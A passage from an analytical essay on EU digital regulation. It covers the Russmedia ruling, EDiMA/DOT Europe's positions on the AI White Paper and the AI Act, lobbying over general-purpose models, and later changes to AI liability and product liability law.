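The judgment concerned the E-Commerce Directive, but August Debouzy's *Toward a Two-Tier Liability Regime for Online Platforms* predicts that the same reasoning will apply under the DSA. Article 2(4) of the DSA supports that view because it leaves data protection law unaffected.

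Lawyers disagree about how much of the exemption is left. Wilson Sonsini regards the ruling as a departure from long-standing case law. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* finds no fundamentally new principle in it, only a strict separation between data protection duties and intermediary liability. VISCHER's *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025) says that talk of the end of the exemption is based on a misunderstanding of the Court's reasoning. The narrower reading is more convincing, because the ruling rests on the GDPR and does not affect a trade mark owner's claim over a counterfeit watch. But the Court did not expressly limit the judgment to marketplaces, and Verfassungsblog (2025) expects platforms to conclude that it might apply to all hosting services. If it does, social networks would be affected most, because their users constantly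 post about other people.

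## What EDiMA said about the AI White Paper

The only known EDiMA comment on the AI White Paper is a short press statement, apparently from the day the paper was published. In it, EDiMA welcomed the Commission's plans in general terms but did not say which AI systems the EU should regulate or how strictly. The association's earliest known detailed requests on AI date from September 2021, after it had become DOT Europe and the Commission had proposed the AI Act.

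### The Commission's plan for high-risk AI

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) outlined binding requirements for "high-risk" AI and left other AI to existing law. A system would normally count as high-risk only if it was used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector. The law would list all these sectors. The particular use would also have to be risky, for example because it could injure someone or seriously affect a person's or company's rights.

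The Commission used a hospital to illustrate the second condition. Healthcare might well be on the list, but a fault in the appointment system would not normally be serious enough to justify new rules. A fault in software that looks for tumours in X-rays presumably would be.

The Commission would treat some uses as high-risk in any sector. It named recruitment, other uses affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance in public places, for instance by their faces. It said it might add other uses affecting consumer rights.

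Developers of high-risk AI would have to train it on data that covered dangerous situations and represented the population well enough to avoid unlawful discrimination. They would also have to keep records of the data and programming, explain what the system could and could not do, and make it accurate and hard to manipulate. People would have to oversee the system, though the form of oversight could vary. An official might approve every refusal of a social security benefit, while a driverless car might only need a stop button. Each duty would fall on whoever could best control the risk, either the developer or the organisation using the system. Foreign companies would have to comply when they offered AI in the EU, so EDiMA's American members could not avoid the rules by developing their AI elsewhere.

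A high-risk system would need a conformity assessment, a check that it met the legal requirements, before it was sold or used. This could involve testing, certification, or an examination of the algorithm and its training data. If the data were inadequate, the developer might have to retrain the system in the EU. A system that continued to learn might need several assessments over its lifetime. Companies whose AI was not high-risk could adopt a voluntary quality label, but they would then have to meet its requirements.

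The Commission addressed AI liability in a companion report, COM(2020) 64. Under the 1985 product liability rules, an injured person had to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Both are difficult to prove if nobody can easily explain why an AI system did what it did. The Commission asked whether the EU should amend those rules and ease the burden of proof in national law. It wanted people harmed by AI to have the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

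### A content filter under the two-part test

Suppose a marketplace uses AI to find counterfeit watches, and the system wrongly suspends an honest seller. The seller may lose most of her income, so the use could well meet the second condition. But the Commission's examples of high-risk sectors included neither online shopping nor social media. If the final list had also left them out, the system would have failed the first condition and would not have been high-risk, however much it harmed the seller.

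Lawmakers could have added online platforms to the list of sectors, or used the exception for consumer rights to cover particular platform tools. In a footnote, the Commission mentioned the detection of terrorist propaganda online only as a benefit of AI.

A high-risk classification would have been expensive for platforms. Counterfeiters change their wording and photographs to get past filters, and platforms update the filters in response. If each major update had required another conformity assessment, fakes might have stayed online longer. But the requirements for representative data and human oversight could have protected honest sellers from wrongful suspension.

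Some EDiMA members' products were much closer to the high-risk category. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, which sells recruitment tools, and both Amazon and Microsoft offered facial recognition software to other organisations. Police use of such software to identify people in the street would have counted as high-risk, but a photo app that suggested the names of a user's friends probably would not have, because the Commission's definition required continuous identification in a public space.

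### EDiMA's statement and the missing consultation response

In EDiMA's press statement, Siada El Ramly said the association was "encouraged by this starting point" and would work with the Commission to turn its vision into reality. She was responding to the whole digital package, which included a data strategy and the strategy paper that announced the DSA. She pointed to EDiMA's January paper, which proposed the Online Responsibility Framework, for its views on how platforms could take on more responsibility. She did not mention high-risk AI, conformity assessment, facial recognition or AI liability.

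The reference to the January paper made sense as a response to the DSA announcement but was little use as a response to the AI White Paper. The framework dealt with illegal content posted by users, so it could not help the Commission decide whether X-ray software needed testing before a hospital bought it. El Ramly did promise "ideas and solutions on each of the areas presented today", which suggests that EDiMA intended to say more about AI.

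Web searches turn up no EDiMA response to the AI consultation, but EDiMA may still have sent one. The European Commission published the contributions as a single archive, and in July 2020 it invited further comments on an inception impact assessment, a short outline of its options for the law. EDiMA could also have completed the questionnaire without attaching a paper. Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, a news item in the legal journal eucrim, reported more than 1,250 contributions, including only about 440 position papers.

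EDiMA's position on high-risk AI in 2020 cannot be inferred from other associations' papers. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a broader industry group, called in its response for a "balanced yet effective regulatory framework", which almost any participant could have endorsed. EDiMA's position is best treated as unknown. EDiMA may have prioritized the DSA, which threatened its members' main businesses more directly.

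### What studies of the consultation found

In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed 505 responses from businesses, campaign groups, research institutes and other bodies in the EU. They expected companies to care more about innovation and other groups more about protection, because companies seek profit and business associations defend their members' commercial interests.

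The responses largely confirmed this. Businesses were less worried about the downsides of AI and preferred looser rules, especially in countries with strong commercial AI sectors. But respondents disagreed mostly about how far regulation should go. All types of respondents, including businesses, expressed concerns about AI and supported some mandatory requirements.

An average for businesses cannot show whether EDiMA also wanted lax rules, or which requirements it would have accepted. The comparison between countries is even less useful. EDiMA was a Belgian association with large American members, so the strength of Belgium's AI sector is a poor guide to their interests.

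Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, sorted 326 of the position papers into six clusters by the themes they emphasised. Companies and business associations wrote about 70 per cent of the papers in the industry-oriented cluster, but companies were also prominent in the largest cluster, which focused on technical governance and included papers from universities and campaign groups. Knowing that a paper came from a trade association would therefore not have been enough to predict its arguments.

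Lake's method was fairly crude because it searched sentences for key words. One rule classified a reference to the Catalan Competition Authority as a statement about competitiveness. The clusters give a useful rough picture of the debate, but they describe any single paper less reliably.

### What DOT Europe asked for in the AI Act

The Commission collected feedback on its AI Act proposal until 6 August 2021 and received 304 replies, according to JD Supra. DOT Europe published its position paper about a month later, in time for Parliament and the Council to consider it as they amended the text. In its press release, DOT Europe supported the Commission's risk-based approach but objected to "vaguely defined categories". In a summary on its website, DOT Europe (2021) also asked for set procedures for amending the definition of high-risk AI.

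The table compares the requests in the press release and the summary with the proposed and adopted laws.

| DOT Europe's request | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Adopted AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude purely statistical and linear programming systems from the definition of AI | Listed statistical and optimisation methods as AI | Drops the list of techniques and requires a system to "infer" how to produce its outputs |
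| Limit high-risk AI to dangerous and harmful uses | Treated every system with a listed use as high-risk | Exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk |
| Set procedures for amending the high-risk definition | Let the Commission add uses | Lets the Commission add, modify or remove uses |
| Change impractical training-data rules | Required data to be "free of errors and complete" | Requires this "to the best extent possible" |
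| Clarify responsibilities along the supply chain | Put most duties on the provider | Adds duties for suppliers of components and general-purpose models |
| Streamline enforcement | Relied mainly on national authorities | Keeps national authorities and gives the Commission responsibility for general-purpose models |

DOT Europe's request about the definition would have mattered to firms that used fairly ordinary software. Under the 2021 proposal, AI could have included programs that use linear programming, which finds the best solution within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for ten vans. The final definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), covers a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. DOT Europe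 therefore got much of what it wanted, but not a blanket exclusion for statistical systems. That exclusion would have been hard to apply because machine learning relies on statistics.

The original training-data rule was impractical if read literally, because a developer with millions of X-rays cannot guarantee that every label is correct. The adopted wording still requires serious work on data quality, and RTR, the Austrian communications regulator, includes data governance among the main duties of high-risk AI providers. The change looks like a sensible correction, regardless of who first asked for it.

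The Act replaced the White Paper's two-part test with two categories of high-risk AI. The first covers AI in products that already need independent safety checks, such as many medical devices. The second covers listed uses in areas that, according to the law firm CMS, include education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. Under the exemption in the table, a program that only sorts job applications by language could avoid the high-risk rules, but one that profiles applicants to rank them could not.

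Content moderation is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Parliament tried in 2023 to add the recommendation systems of the largest social networks, but the final Act left them out. DOT Europe had opposed widening that list in a November 2022 video campaign, arguing that it would raise development costs and discourage innovation. That argument does not address whether a recommendation system can cause serious harm. A stronger reason for leaving these systems out was that the DSA already required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create.

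DOT Europe's request about the supply chain affected some of its members much more than others. Suppose a bank builds a tool for assessing loan applicants on top of a general-purpose model from Google. The bank knows what the tool is for, but Google knows far more about how the model works. If the law put every duty on the bank, it might be unable to comply without Google's help.

In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, Schyns (2023) used documents released under freedom of information rules to show how large technology companies wanted to divide duties under the AI Act. Google argued that general-purpose systems were not themselves high-risk and that their developers would find some of the Act's requirements difficult or impossible to meet. It wanted companies that adapted these systems for high-risk uses to be responsible for compliance. Microsoft told the Council's Czech presidency that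 the Act did not need a section on general-purpose AI.

The adopted Act contains a chapter on general-purpose models. Developers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them, and developers of the most powerful models have extra safety duties. DOT Europe got the clearer rules on responsibilities it wanted, but Google and Microsoft did not get the exemption they sought.

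The similarities between DOT Europe's requests and the Act are weak evidence of influence. The final definition of AI closely follows one from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Lake found that arguments about regulatory design and oversight matched the adopted text better than broad appeals to values or innovation. Lake attributed this mainly to lawmakers being able to turn such arguments into enforceable rules more easily, and did not treat a match as proof of successful lobbying. Most of DOT Europe's requests concerned definitions and duties, which are easy to write into a law.

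### High-risk rules and AI liability since 2024

Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards and other support were ready, but no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In March 2026 Parliament and the Council both supported a delay but preferred fixed dates.

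The same package contained changes similar to those DOT Europe had requested in 2021. The European Commission wanted to reduce the registration burden for systems used in high-risk areas for tasks that are not high-risk. It also wanted to centralise oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models, which would simplify enforcement for companies that offer them across the EU.

The AI Act did not settle the questions in the Commission's 2020 liability report. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people suing under national fault-based rules. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later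 that year.

The EU did replace the 1985 product liability rules with a new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, which expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient whose tumour the X-ray software missed could claim against its developer without proving negligence. If technical complexity made the case excessively difficult to prove, a court could presume that the software was defective or that the defect caused the injury. A claim against the hospital or doctor would still depend on national law, and the withdrawn directive might have helped with such a claim.

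The new directive also makes some online marketplaces potentially liable for defective products. A marketplace can be liable if it appears to be the seller under the test in Article 6 of the DSA and does not identify a responsible business in the EU within a month of the injured person's request. A buyer whose charger has caught fire may then be able to claim against the marketplace even if the seller has disappeared.
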